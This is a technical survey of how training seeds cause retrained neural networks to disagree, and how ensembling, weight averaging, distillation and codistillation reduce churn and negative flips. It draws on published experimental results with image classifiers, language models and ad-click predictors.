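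Weight averaging works better when the models start from the same pretrained weights and stay close to each other. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained model many times and averaged the resulting weights. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best single model and took no more compute to run. The fine-tuned models differed in training settings as well as randomness, so the gain does not measure the effect of averaging over seeds alone.

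The effect on seed variance follows from a simple approximation. If the fine-tuned weights $\theta_i$ are close enough together for the output to change almost linearly between them, then

$$f\Big(\frac1K\sum_i\theta_i\Big)\approx\frac1K\sum_i f(\theta_i).$$

The averaged model then behaves like the ensemble, and its fine-tuning variance falls to about $\sigma^2/K$, without the added $v$. But the variance from the shared pretraining run remains. In Chang and colleagues' refusal experiment, it accounted for most of the seed-related differences in which prompts a model refused.

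## Where differences between seeds come from, and when a larger model does as well

A seed ensemble is usually more accurate than its members, and researchers explain this in two ways. One explanation is that each training run learns only some of the features that identify a class, and the ensemble combines them. The other is that a network's finite size adds noise to each run's output, and larger networks have less of this noise. The explanations lead to different predictions about whether one large model can replace an ensemble and whether the choice of seed will matter less as models grow.

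### Runs that learn different features

Averaging helps even when the ensemble members share their architecture and training data and all classify every training image correctly. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) attributes this to many datasets being "multi-view", meaning that most examples contain several features, any one of which is enough to identify the class. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (Pham, Cho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car, which a network can recognise by its headlights, wheels or windows.

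Suppose 80% of car photographs show both headlights and wheels, 10% show only headlights, and 10% show only wheels.

1. The random initial weights happen to favour one feature, say headlights, and the network learns it.
2. Headlights are enough to classify 90% of the training photographs. Once the network gets these right, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient.
3. The remaining 10% show only wheels. They are too few to teach the network what wheels look like, so it memorises them one by one and reaches 100% training accuracy.
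4. Memorising does not help with new photographs, so the network misses the 10% of cars that show only wheels.

A network trained with another seed may learn to recognise cars by their wheels and miss those that show only headlights. If an ensemble contains both kinds of network, the members that learned the visible feature make confident predictions and the others make uncertain ones, so the average is correct. If each feature is equally likely to be learned, all $K$ members learn the same one with probability $2^{1-K}$. The expected error therefore falls from 10% for one network to 5% for two, 1.25% for four and 0.08% for eight.

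In this example, half of all pairs of networks learn different features, and each such pair disagrees on 20% of the photographs. The average churn is therefore 10%, the same as the error rate, as Jordan's calibration argument predicts.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a result of this kind for a two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent on data with a multi-view structure. For some value $\mu$ that depends on the data, the result holds with high probability.

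| Model | Test error | If $\mu$ is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$ | about 10% |
| Seed ensemble | at most $0.01\mu$ | at most 0.2% |
| Student of the ensemble | at most $0.01\mu$ | at most 0.2% |
| Student of a single network | at most $0.26\mu$ | at most 5.2% |

The ensemble needs a modest number of members, constant up to logarithmic factors. The students have the same architecture as the members and train on the same inputs.

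The student of the ensemble does well because soft targets still provide a training signal after it classifies an image correctly. With an ordinary label, the gradient fades once the network recognises a car by its headlights, so training no longer pushes it to learn wheels. Suppose one car's headlights look a little like a cat's eyes. Only the members that learned headlights give "cat" some probability, so the ensemble's average might be 90% car and 10% cat. A student that relies on one feature cannot match such averages across many photographs, so training continues until it has learned both.

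Distilling a single network, known as self-distillation, helps for a related reason. The student learns its teacher's feature from the soft targets and may learn a different one because of its own seed. In the car example, the two features differ half the time, which gives an expected error of 5%, the same as an ensemble of two.

The theorem is about accuracy, but it also implies that distilled students would rarely disagree. Churn cannot exceed the sum of two models' error rates, so with $\mu$ at 20%, two students distilled from separate ensembles would disagree on at most 0.4% of inputs. Two single networks in the car example disagree on 10%. If real data matched the theorem's assumptions, distillation would preserve nearly all of the ensemble's consistency.

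### Testing the multi-view account

A seed ensemble of ten networks has ten times the parameters of one network, so its advantage might come from size alone. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten networks jointly as one large model that sums their outputs. They repeated the comparison with random-feature models, in which the features come from the random initial weights and training changes only how the model combines them.

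| Model | Neural network (ResNet-28-2), CIFAR-100 | Random-feature model, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 76.4% | 69.2% (best of ten) |
| Ensemble of ten | 81.1% | 73.3% |
| Ten models trained jointly | 73.2% | 74.7% |
| Student of the ensemble | 79.0% | 68.8% |
| Student of a single model | 78.1% | 66.1% |

For neural networks, joint training did worse than a single model, so the ensemble's gain did not come from having more parameters. According to the multi-view account, joint training did worse because the joint model stops learning features as soon as its combined output fits the labels. For random-feature models, joint training beat the ensemble, and no student kept the ensemble's gain. Explanations that work for random features, including much of the exact theory of ensembles, may therefore not apply to networks that learn their own features.

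The neural student kept 56% of the ensemble's gain in accuracy, well below what the theorem predicts. Real images may have more features than a student can learn from the training set, or the student's training may not reach the best solution, as in Stanton and colleagues' experiments.

In another test, Allen-Zhu and Li built artificial datasets from Gaussian inputs, with labels generated by a second network. Accuracy varied more between runs than it did on real images, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1 point, but averaging the runs did not improve it. Variation between seeds is therefore not enough to make an ensemble more accurate.

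They also argue that variance reduction cannot explain the gain on CIFAR-100, because single networks differ by only 0.1 to 0.4 points in accuracy while the ensemble gains three to five. This argument is weaker, because averaging reduces the variance of the outputs for individual images, which can be large even when accuracy hardly varies. The experiment shows that the ensemble does more than compensate for a few bad runs, but it doesn't rule out the $1/K$ law.

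Allen-Zhu and Li distilled ten students with different seeds and averaged them. For ResNet-28-2, averaging raised the students' accuracy by 1.4 points, from 78.9% to 80.4%, compared with a gain of 4.8 points for the original networks. Across six architectures, the students gained about a quarter to a half as much as the original networks. Since averaging only helps when members disagree, the students probably differed less from each other than ordinary runs do. This evidence is indirect, because accuracy gains do not measure disagreement exactly. The students' accuracy varied almost as much as that of the original networks, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.23 points respectively.

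Pham and colleagues looked for a case where the multi-view account fails. On that account, a student adds its own features to its teacher's, so accuracy should keep rising as each student is distilled into another. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and distilled it three times in a row, weighting the labels and the teacher equally.

| Training images | Original | First student | Second student | Third student |
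|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without strong augmentation | 95.57% | 95.84% | 95.60% | 95.59% |
| With strong augmentation | 97.15% | 97.40% | 97.36% | 97.38% |

Without strong augmentation, the later students lost nearly all of the first student's gain, though the account implies they should have kept their teacher's features. The evidence is not conclusive, because the figures average three runs and the differences are small. Under strong augmentation, accuracy rose in every round to 97.44% with less weight on the labels and 97.43% with more. Pham and colleagues instead propose that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. A training method that directly seeks flat minima reached 96.25% without strong augmentation, more than any of the students.

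### Noise from finite size

The competing account starts from the number of parameters. Suppose that a network's output equals an average that depends on its size plus noise that depends on its seed, and that the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of parameters $N$. Let $B(N)$ be the shared error of networks of that size. The expected squared errors are then

$$\text{ensemble of }K\text{ networks: }\;B(N)+\frac{c}{KN},\qquad \text{one network }K\text{ times as large: }\;B(KN)+\frac{c}{KN},$$

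where $c$ is a constant. Both options reduce the noise equally. They differ in the shared error, which the ensemble cannot reduce and the larger network may. If shared error falls with size, one network of 1.2 billion parameters should be at least as good as four of 300 million.

The random-feature results of Allen-Zhu and Li fit this account, since training ten models jointly worked better than averaging ten trained separately. Kim, Kotha and colleagues cite several theoretical models in which ensembling does not outperform a larger model, including the random-feature ensembles analyzed by Ruben and colleagues (2024).

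The main evidence for real networks comes from *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022), which compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 classifiers with a single wider network on CIFAR-10. The two had almost the same Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Abe and colleagues then calculated how much each option improved on one ResNet-18 for every image. The improvements were strongly correlated, so mostly the same images benefited from averaging and from a wider network.

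The average gain from ensembling on an image equals the disagreement among the members, by Krogh and Vedelsby's identity. The correlation therefore means that members disagree most on the images that a larger model handles better. We would expect this if disagreement reflects the limits of small networks. But a network that has learned more features would also improve on those images, so the result does not exclude the multi-view account.

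Abe and colleagues also tested the common claim that an ensemble's members disagree more on unfamiliar data, which would provide a warning that a single model cannot. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as $U=1-\sum_y p(y)^2$, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty is the average uncertainty of its members plus their disagreement. For example, if three members give "yes" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 on a yes-or-no question, their average uncertainty is 0.38 and their disagreement is 0.11, so the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.49.

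The members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but each member was also less certain on those images. Among images with the same average uncertainty across members, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar data. This held for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The ensembles were also as accurate on shifted data as one would predict for a single model with the same accuracy on ordinary data. An ensemble is better than its members in both respects, but a sufficiently good single model can match it.

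*Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) compared one wide image classifier with an ensemble of thinner, independently trained ones that had the same total number of parameters. When that total was large enough, the ensemble did better. This conflicts with the simple formula above, under which splitting a network helps only if larger networks have more shared error.

### Where the two accounts conflict

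| Question | Each run learns some of the features | Finite size adds noise |
|---|---|---|
| With equal total parameters, which does better? | The ensemble can | The larger model, or neither |
| Can a student as small as one member match the ensemble? | Largely, because it can learn the collected features | Not in general, because it has only a member's capacity |
| What happens to disagreement between seeds as models grow? | It can persist, because training still stops once the labels fit | It shrinks |

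The last row matters most for consistency across retraining. If finite model size causes the differences between seeds, they will fade as developers move to larger models, even without an ensemble. If the differences arise because each run learns a different set of sufficient features and stops there, larger models may still differ between seeds.

The evidence from the experiments above is mixed. Larger Pythia models became more alike during training than smaller ones did. But in Chang and colleagues' refusal experiment, sharing a pretraining run had nearly the same effect at 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The two accounts could each be partly right, since a small network may both be noisy and miss features.

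### A test on language models

Kim, Kotha and colleagues compared the two options for language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They asked how low the loss can go when the amount of text is fixed but computation is unlimited. In their main experiments, the models were trained on the same 200 million tokens of web text several times.

Larger models trained in the usual way eventually got worse, because they overfitted the small dataset. Kim and colleagues prevented this by tuning the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) for each model size. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With this tuning, loss fell steadily as models grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A fitted curve gives a limiting loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large single model.

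They then trained several models of 300 million parameters that differed only in their initial weights and data order, and averaged their logits. The excess loss shrank roughly as $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of models, as expected from the earlier theory. The estimated limit of the loss for infinitely many models was 3.34, and three models were enough to get below 3.43.

| Model | Parameters in use | Loss |
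|---|---|---|
| Best single model of 300 million parameters | 0.3 billion | 3.57 |
| Single models, estimated limit | Unlimited | 3.43 |
| Ensembles of 300-million models, estimated limit | Unlimited | 3.34 |
| The same with members tuned for ensembling, estimated limit | Unlimited | 3.27 |
| Eight members tuned for ensembling | 2.4 billion | 3.32 |
| Student of those eight | 0.3 billion | 3.36 |
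| Student of one such member | 0.3 billion | 3.43 |

These are log losses, so a drop from 3.57 to 3.32 raises the geometric mean probability that the model gives to the next token by about 28%.

The eight-member ensemble has a lower loss than the limit of 3.34 because its members trained for twice as many passes with half the weight decay, the settings that produced the best ensembles. One such member has a loss of 3.71 on its own, much worse than the best single model, but eight together reach 3.32. By the identity for log loss, the difference of 0.39 is the members' average divergence from the ensemble. If eight members achieve seven-eighths of the possible reduction, the limit for these settings should be about 3.26, close to the 3.27 that Kim and colleagues got by fitting a curve.

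Kim and colleagues suggest that members fitted more closely to the data may learn more varied features. But the noise account also predicts that a large ensemble will work better with such members. Less weight decay can lower the error that members share while increasing the variance, and a large ensemble removes most of the variance. The effect of tuning therefore doesn't help decide between the accounts.

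The comparison of limits does help, because under the simple noise account an infinitely large model should be at least as good as any number of smaller ones. The estimated limit for single models was 0.09 higher than the limit for ensembles. Kim and colleagues warn that the limits are rough estimates, although repeating the single-model fit with other seeds changed its limit by at most 0.02. The single-model curve was fitted to four sizes, and the largest had an unusually shallow design, which may have made large models look worse than they could be.

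The ensemble's advantage also appears without extrapolation. On three benchmarks of science questions and everyday reasoning, an ensemble of five models with 300 million parameters each averaged 63.0%, while a single model of nearly the same total size, 1.4 billion parameters, averaged 60.7%.

Ensembles of models with 150 million parameters had a worse estimated limit than single models of unlimited size, so averaging could not make up for members that were too small. Increasing both the size and the number of members gave the lowest estimate, 3.17. The experiment is therefore evidence that noise from finite size is not a complete explanation. It also shows that small models share errors that larger ones avoid.

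The result may also depend on having little data. These models were trained on the same text 8 or 16 times and had up to 140 times as many parameters per token as standard practice recommends. Ensembles kept their advantage with up to 1.6 billion tokens, which is still a small amount for pretraining. The advantage may be smaller for models trained on each text only once.

### From eight models to one

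Kim and colleagues distilled the ensemble by generating text from it without a prompt, then training a fresh model of 300 million parameters on nine parts generated text to one part real text. The student reached a loss of 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size. It matched an ensemble of four and did better than the estimated limit for single models trained in the ordinary way.

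A small model can therefore represent most of what eight models learned, although it does not learn this from ordinary training. This fits the multi-view account better than the noise account, because the small model evidently had enough capacity for the additional knowledge but lacked a training signal that would lead to it.

Not all of the 83% comes from averaging over seeds, though. A student of one member reached a loss of 3.43, improving two-thirds as much as the ensemble's student (0.14 against 0.21). Allen-Zhu and Li would count this as a hidden ensemble of teacher and student, but it could also reflect the benefit of training on more varied text. Either way, the student needed real data. A single model's student had a loss of 3.44 when trained on equal parts real and generated text, but 4.07 when trained on generated text alone, which was worse than its teacher's 3.71.

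Kim and colleagues also compared generating the text by averaging the ensemble members' logits at every token with having individual members write it separately. The second method gave better students, although the paper reports no figures for the difference. This supports the concern that token-by-token averaging can mix incompatible continuations, even when the teachers differ only in their seed. Another possible reason is that text from separate members is more varied.

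**Initial weights and data order.** Training was deterministic, so Kim and colleagues could vary each source of randomness separately. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Varying either one alone gave most of the benefit of ensembling, and data order gave somewhat more than initial weights. This agrees with Summers and Dinneen's finding that any source of variation produces nearly the full effect. Averaging runs whose losses differed by less than 0.01 still improved the loss by many times that amount.

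All these results concern loss and benchmark accuracy. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often two students, each distilled from a new ensemble, would give the same answer. Lower loss does not necessarily mean more agreement, since the Pythia runs became less alike for a time while their predictions improved. The student that kept 83% of the improvement in loss could have kept a larger or smaller share of the reduction in seed variance.

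### When seeds supply little diversity

Averaging over seeds can add little if training leads every run to nearly the same function. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*. They adapted Qwen3-Omni, a pretrained model with about 30 billion parameters, to predict brain activity in people watching films. They kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only small LoRA matrices and a linear layer that predicted activity in 1,000 brain regions.

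They trained this model with 15 seeds. The score, a correlation between predicted and measured activity, averaged 0.3261 with a standard deviation of 0.0002. To see whether the runs differed more than their scores did, Ying and colleagues compared how each run had changed the pretrained model. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

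| What they compared between two seeds | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Changes to the weights | 0.03 |
| Changes to the output of a single adapted component | 0.15 |
| Changes to the internal features after one layer | 0.36 |
| Changes to the internal features after 16 layers | 0.60 |
| Changes to the features used for prediction (layer 32) | 0.86 |

The changes to the weights looked unrelated between seeds because LoRA starts from random matrices that restrict the directions in which the weights can move. But their effects on the model's features became more alike from layer to layer, and the changes to the predictions had a correlation of 0.93. Comparing weights would therefore have greatly overstated how much the models differed.

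The seed-specific part of a prediction was about 10% of the size of the whole prediction, or about 1% of its variance. It had almost no correlation with the measured brain activity (−0.003), so it was noise. By a rough calculation, removing all of it would raise the score from 0.326 to only about 0.328. Ensembles that varied only the seed stopped improving at about 12 members. A mixed pool of 261 models reached 0.348, and Ying and colleagues attribute its useful diversity mainly to different pretrained models and ways of reading out the predictions.

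Single runs of such a pipeline already agree closely across fine-tuning seeds, so an ensemble would add little consistency. However, all 15 runs share any errors of the pretrained model.

Sharing a pretrained model does not always make the runs so similar. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. Across three mathematics benchmarks, one model scored 35.8% on average, an ensemble of two scored 38.8%, and an ensemble of eight scored 40.6%, though all the models started from the same weights. Averaging the weights of the eight models instead of their outputs gave 41.3%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained LoRA runs to reason in Greek, and these also differed by 7.7 points, so small adapters do not guarantee agreement either. The brain-encoding runs made only one pass through their data and fitted a smooth numerical target,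 which may have left less room for different solutions, but neither team tested this.

An ensemble can include more of the differences between models if its members also have separate pretraining runs. For refusals, most of the seed-related variation in which prompts a model fails on came from pretraining. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) tested ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalised better than those that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, but they still made errors that all their members shared.

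## Measured agreement between retrained models

To find out whether distillation makes a model more consistent, researchers have to train the model at least twice and compare the predictions. Several teams did this between 2018 and 2022 with image classifiers, ad-click predictors and small language models. In most of their experiments, retrained students agreed with each other more than ordinary models did. The clearest exception was a command parser, for which students distilled from an ensemble agreed slightly less.

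### Codistillation

In codistillation, several models train at the same time and learn from one another, without a separate teacher. *Large Scale Distributed Neural Network Training Through Online Distillation* (Anil, Pereyra and colleagues, 2018) requires that all the models share an architecture and a dataset, and that they start learning from each other before any of them has finished training.

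1. Each model starts from its own random weights and trains on the correct labels alone for a fixed number of steps. At this stage the other models' predictions are too poor to be useful targets, and the delay keeps the models different for longer.
2. Each model then adds a term to its loss that pulls its prediction towards the average prediction of the others. For model $i$, an input $x$ and a label $y$, the loss becomes
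$$\phi\big(y,f_i(x)\big)+\psi\Big(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}f_j(x),\;f_i(x)\Big),$$
where $\phi$ is the ordinary loss and $\psi$ penalises disagreement.
3. Each model updates only its own weights and treats the others' predictions as fixed soft targets.
4. After training, the engineer keeps any one of the models and discards the rest.

Codistillation was mainly meant to speed up training on many machines. In one language-modelling test, training two models and then distilling them took 27,000 steps in total, while two codistilled models reached roughly the same loss after 10,000. The machines rarely have to communicate, because each model can learn from an old copy of the other. Using copies 50 updates out of date did little harm.

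Anil and colleagues also tested whether codistillation makes predictions more reproducible. They used the Criteo dataset of about 43 million online advertisements, where the task is to predict the probability of a click. They trained each kind of model repeatedly and measured the mean absolute difference between the probabilities that two retrains predicted. The figures below are averages over five repetitions, plus or minus half the range.

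| Model | Log loss | Difference between retrains |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.4480 ± 0.001 | 0.029 ± 0.001 |
| Ensemble of two | 0.4461 ± 0.0002 | 0.022 ± 0.002 |
| One of two codistilled networks | 0.4458 ± 0.002 | 0.019 ± 0.002 |

Codistillation reduced the difference between retrained models by 35%, and the ensemble by 24%. The square-root rule predicts a reduction of about 29% for an average of two independent models. The ranges for the ensemble and the codistilled network overlap, so the experiment shows that codistillation is about as good as an ensemble, but not that it is better. If the differences keep the same general shape, a 35% reduction removes about 57% of the variance.

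Each retrain of the codistilled model repeated the training of both networks, so this tests the whole pipeline. Log loss improved by 0.0022, which is barely larger than the half-range of 0.002, so the improvement may be due to chance.

### Image classifiers

In 2021, Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested whether ordinary distillation also reduces churn. They used five image datasets, including CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 categories), iNaturalist (photographs of plant and animal species) and SVHN (house numbers). They trained each kind of model ten times, with new initial weights, data order and augmentation for every run. The teacher was an ensemble of two models.

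They also changed the codistillation method in three ways. The loss uses the KL divergence in both directions, each step updates both models together, and the agreement term grows gradually instead of starting at full strength. They believe the gradual start matters because the models begin to align before they have moved far apart.

The table gives churn in percent, with accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Single model | Ensemble of two | Student of two | Codistilled model |
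|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7 (94.0) | 4.0 (94.8) | 4.5 (94.6) | 4.3 (94.6) |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.8 (73.3) | 20.2 (76.3) | 18.9 (76.3) | 17.7 (76.6) |
| ImageNet | 15.2 (76.0) | 11.1 (77.2) | 12.9 (75.8) | 11.5 (76.7) |
| iNaturalist | 27.0 (61.0) | Not reported | 25.3 (61.1) | 21.7 (61.6) |
| SVHN | 14.3 (87.2) | Not reported | 9.8 (88.8) | 8.5 (89.6) |

The ensembles reduced churn by 24% to 30%, close to the 29% that the square-root rule predicts. Distillation also reduced churn on every dataset, but the reduction ranged from 6% on iNaturalist to 31% on SVHN. The student kept 74% of the ensemble's reduction on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. On ImageNet it kept none of the ensemble's gain in accuracy, so a student can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

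The codistilled models had lower churn than the students on all five datasets, and they needed two training runs instead of three. But with the original cross-entropy version of codistillation, churn on iNaturalist was 26.9%, almost the same as for single models.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues do not say whether they trained new teachers for every student, which affects how the student results should be interpreted. If churn is proportional to the standard deviation of the outputs, then on CIFAR-10 the ensemble has 0.49 times the variance of a single run, and the students have 0.61 times that variance.

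- If every student had new teachers, 0.61 is the pipeline variance. The teachers contribute 0.49 and the student's own seed adds about 0.12.
- If all ten students had the same teachers, 0.61 is the student variance alone. Adding 0.49 for the teachers gives a pipeline variance of 1.10, slightly worse than training one ordinary model.

On CIFAR-100, the students had less churn than the ensemble. If each run used new teachers and the pipeline formula held exactly, the student variance would have to be negative, which is impossible. This does not prove that the students shared their teachers, because the codistilled models also had less churn than the ensemble even though both models were new in each run. Training a model to agree with another may widen the margin between its top two answers, or make it copy only part of the other model's peculiarities. Either effect would lower churn further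 than averaging does.

**Agreement on mistakes.** On ImageNet, codistilled models agree with each other more than students do because they repeat each other's mistakes more often. They are no more consistent than students on images they classify correctly. When a model classified an image correctly, a retrained model disagreed with it 5.9% of the time for single models, 4.9% for students and 5.1% for codistilled models. When the model was wrong, the figures were 44.8%, 38.0% and 32.4%. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show the same pattern.

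**Confidence.** A model's margin is the gap in probability between its two most probable answers. Two models can give different top answers only if the absolute differences between their probabilities, summed over all classes, exceed the smaller of their margins. Churn should therefore also fall if each model becomes more confident, even if their probabilities do not become more similar.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues penalized the entropy of the predictions, which rewards confidence, to test whether this reduces churn. By itself, the penalty only lowered churn on ImageNet from 15.2% to 14.9%. Combined with codistillation, it lowered churn from 11.5% to 11.1%, but the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 2.4% to 3.9%.

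Switching off weight decay on CIFAR-10 raised the churn of single models from 5.7% to 8.4%. Ordinary weight decay thus reduced churn by about a third, roughly as much as adding a second ensemble member, and raised accuracy by 2.4 points.

### A command parser

In *Reducing Model Churn*, Hidey, Liu and Goel (2022) of Google Assistant compared ensembling, distillation and codistillation for voice assistants. They chose a model that turns spoken commands into structured instructions and is small enough for a real service, with about 14 million parameters and a pretrained four-layer BERT encoder. For the command "play new matchbox 20", for example, the model treated "matchbox 20" as an artist after one training run and as a song title after another.

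They trained each kind of model ten times on each of four public datasets, with new initial weights and data order each time, and measured the share of commands for which all ten runs produced exactly the same output. This is a stricter test than churn between two models. If all ten runs agree on 78% of commands, the average churn between two runs could be anywhere from 4.4%, if only one run differs on each remaining command, to 22%, if all ten outputs differ.

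| Share of commands on which all ten runs agree | TOP | TOPv2 | MTOP | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 77.9% | 78.5% | 72.5% | 78.4% |
| Ensemble of three | 86.2% | 88.2% | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| Student of an ensemble of three | 77.3% | 77.7% | 72.0% | 77.8% |
| Codistilled model | 78.0% | 79.5% | 73.0% | 82.6% |
| Single model, with label smoothing | 75.5% | 78.2% | 73.6% | 80.3% |
| Student, with label smoothing | 76.2% | 78.8% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
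| Codistilled model, with label smoothing | 80.4% | 83.0% | 74.9% | 84.8% |

The ensembles raised agreement by 6 to 12 points. Without label smoothing, their students agreed with each other slightly less than single models did on every dataset, so distillation kept none of the gain. Hidey and colleagues do not say whether each student had new teachers, but this hardly affects the result, because sharing teachers could only have made the students more alike.

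Label smoothing takes some of each label's weight, here 10%, from the correct token and spreads it equally over all tokens. Codistillation with label smoothing, the combination Hidey and colleagues recommend, raised agreement by 1 to 5 points over a single model that also used smoothing. Distillation and codistillation changed accuracy by less than 0.8 points in every case, while the ensembles improved it by 0.9 to 4.5 points.

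Distillation may have failed here because soft targets are useful only if they contain more information than the labels, and these may have added little. Anil and colleagues showed this effect on CIFAR-100, where a student reached 69.5% accuracy when its teacher had fitted the training data almost perfectly, but 70.7% with a different checkpoint of the teacher. Hidey and colleagues distilled on the same commands that the teachers had trained on, and always gave the student the correct preceding tokens. The teachers may have been nearly certain of each next token, which would leave the student little to learn about how the ensemble handles doubtful commands.

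Their tests with wrong labels fit this explanation. They replaced a tenth of the training labels with another model's second-best output, to simulate a developer labeling data with an older system. No model used label smoothing in this test. On TOP, unanimous agreement was 65.1% for single models, 72.4% for students and 74.5% for ensembles. On TOPv2, it was 70.9%, 76.6% and 79.8%. With these noisy labels, students kept 77% of the ensemble's gain on TOP and 65% on TOPv2, compared with less than a fifth on the other two datasets. This agrees with the argument that soft targets help by removing label noise, but nobody has tested whether near-certain teachers caused the failure with clean labels.

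Hidey and colleagues also report how often all ten runs give the correct output. Subtracting this from the agreement rate gives the share of commands on which all ten make the same mistake. On TOPv2, that share was 5.3% for single models and 7.8% for ensembles, and it was higher for ensembles on all four datasets. The ensembles were more accurate overall, but some of their added agreement was on wrong outputs, as averaging should produce when most seeds make the same mistake.

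### Replacing a deployed model

A developer who updates a model in use may care most about negative flips, the inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, ensembles of eight models greatly reduced negative flips. Their method, ELODI (Ensemble Logit Difference Inhibition), is designed to keep that benefit in a single model.

For each new version, the engineer trains eight networks of that version's architecture with different seeds, distills their average into a single student network and deploys only the student. The engineer doesn't use the old version to train the student. Successive students resemble each other because each is trained to match an average, and averaging removes most of the variance caused by the seeds.

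The distillation loss is the squared difference between the logits of the student and the ensemble, computed only over the ten classes with the highest logits. These classes are the most likely to become the top prediction. On ImageNet, using ten classes worked at least as well as using all 1,000.

| Update | Measure | Single models | Ensembles of eight | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | Negative flips | 4.30% | 1.95% | 2.11% |
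| | Error of the new model | 24.66% | 22.44% | 23.10% |
| iNaturalist, ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | Negative flips | 4.76% | 2.10% | 2.46% |
| | Error of the new model | 35.95% | 29.47% | 34.29% |
| News articles, BERT to retrained BERT | Negative flips | 0.934% | 0.263% | 0.289% |
| | Error of the new model | 5.95% | 5.62% | 5.89% |

The students again kept more of the reduction in negative flips (93%, 86% and 96%) than of the reduction in error (70%, 26% and 18%). The smaller image model lost some accuracy on ImageNet, where the ResNet-18 student had an error of 30.95%, compared with 30.24% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

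The news result is the cleanest test of retraining because the architecture and data stay the same, but it involves few flips. The test set has 7,600 articles, so the three flip rates correspond to 71, 20 and 22 articles. These counts show a large improvement over single models, but the difference between 20 and 22 is too small to show whether the students or the ensembles are more consistent.

Negative flips fell steadily as the number of teachers grew from one to eight. Using teachers with eight different architectures gave no further benefit. Their flip rate was 2.25%, compared with 2.18% for teachers that differed only in their seed.

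A developer can instead distill the new model from the deployed one, which takes much less compute because it needs no ensemble. Heinrich Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied this approach in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*. Zhao and colleagues note that its experiments cover images, text and tabular data.

In their own comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to imitate the ResNet-18 it was replacing. Negative flips fell from 4.30% to 3.20%, but the new model's error rose from 24.7% to 28.4% because it was copying a weaker model. Focal distillation, which gives more weight to the examples the old model got right, did better on both measures, with 2.90% negative flips and 26.3% error. ELODI had fewer flips than either and the lowest error.

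Distilling from the deployed model preserves what that training run learned, including its accidental mistakes. In the pipeline formula, this is distillation from a single teacher, which passes on all of the teacher's seed variance, so starting again from new seeds would change both the original model and its successors. ELODI instead reduces the variance, so it also lowers negative flips between non-adjacent versions. In a chain of three successive models, negative flips between pairs were 2.0% to 2.3% with ELODI and 3.9% to 4.4% without it.

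New model versions are often trained on new data, and seed ensembles cannot average over that change. Zhao and colleagues trained the old ResNet-18 on half of the ImageNet photographs in each class and the new ResNet-50 on all of them. Negative flips were 3.52% for single models, 2.11% for ensembles and 2.21% for ELODI students, so ELODI still removed more than a third of the flips. Focal distillation reduced flips to 2.65% but raised the new model's error to 33.1%, because its teacher had learned from only half the data. The old data were a subset of the new, so the test does not show what would happen with two separate samples.

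### Pushing members apart

Codistillation trains models to match each other's predictions and keeps one of them, whereas Shamir and Coviello's anti-distillation trains the members of an ensemble to differ in their predictions and keeps them all.

For member $i$ and example $t$ in a minibatch of $k$ examples, let $z_{i,t}$ be the logit. The method estimates how similar two members' outputs are and penalises the square of that similarity:

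$$C_{ij}=\frac1k\sum_{t=1}^{k}z_{i,t}\,z_{j,t},\qquad \mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{label}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2.$$

A larger $\lambda$ pushes the members further apart. Shamir and Coviello tested the method on a private advertising dataset with hundreds of billions of examples. They trained each version twice and measured the relative difference between the two models' predicted click probabilities. The changes in log loss and ranking loss below are relative to the ordinary ensemble, and lower is better.

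| Model | Difference between retrains | Log loss | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.25% | +0.22% | +1.10% |
| Ensemble of three | 6.5% | 0 | 0 |
| With penalty, $\lambda=0.5$ | 4.73% | +0.38% | +0.07% |
| With penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 4.22% | +0.90% | +0.13% |
| With penalty, $\lambda=5$ | 2.88% | +4.66% | +0.34% |

The ordinary ensemble reduced the difference by 42%, as the square-root rule predicts for three independent members. Adding the penalty reduced it further. Even the weakest penalty gave a higher log loss than a single network, although the ensemble still ranked advertisements much better. Both retrains started from the same initial weights, so the differences came from the order of the data and updates in a system with many machines.

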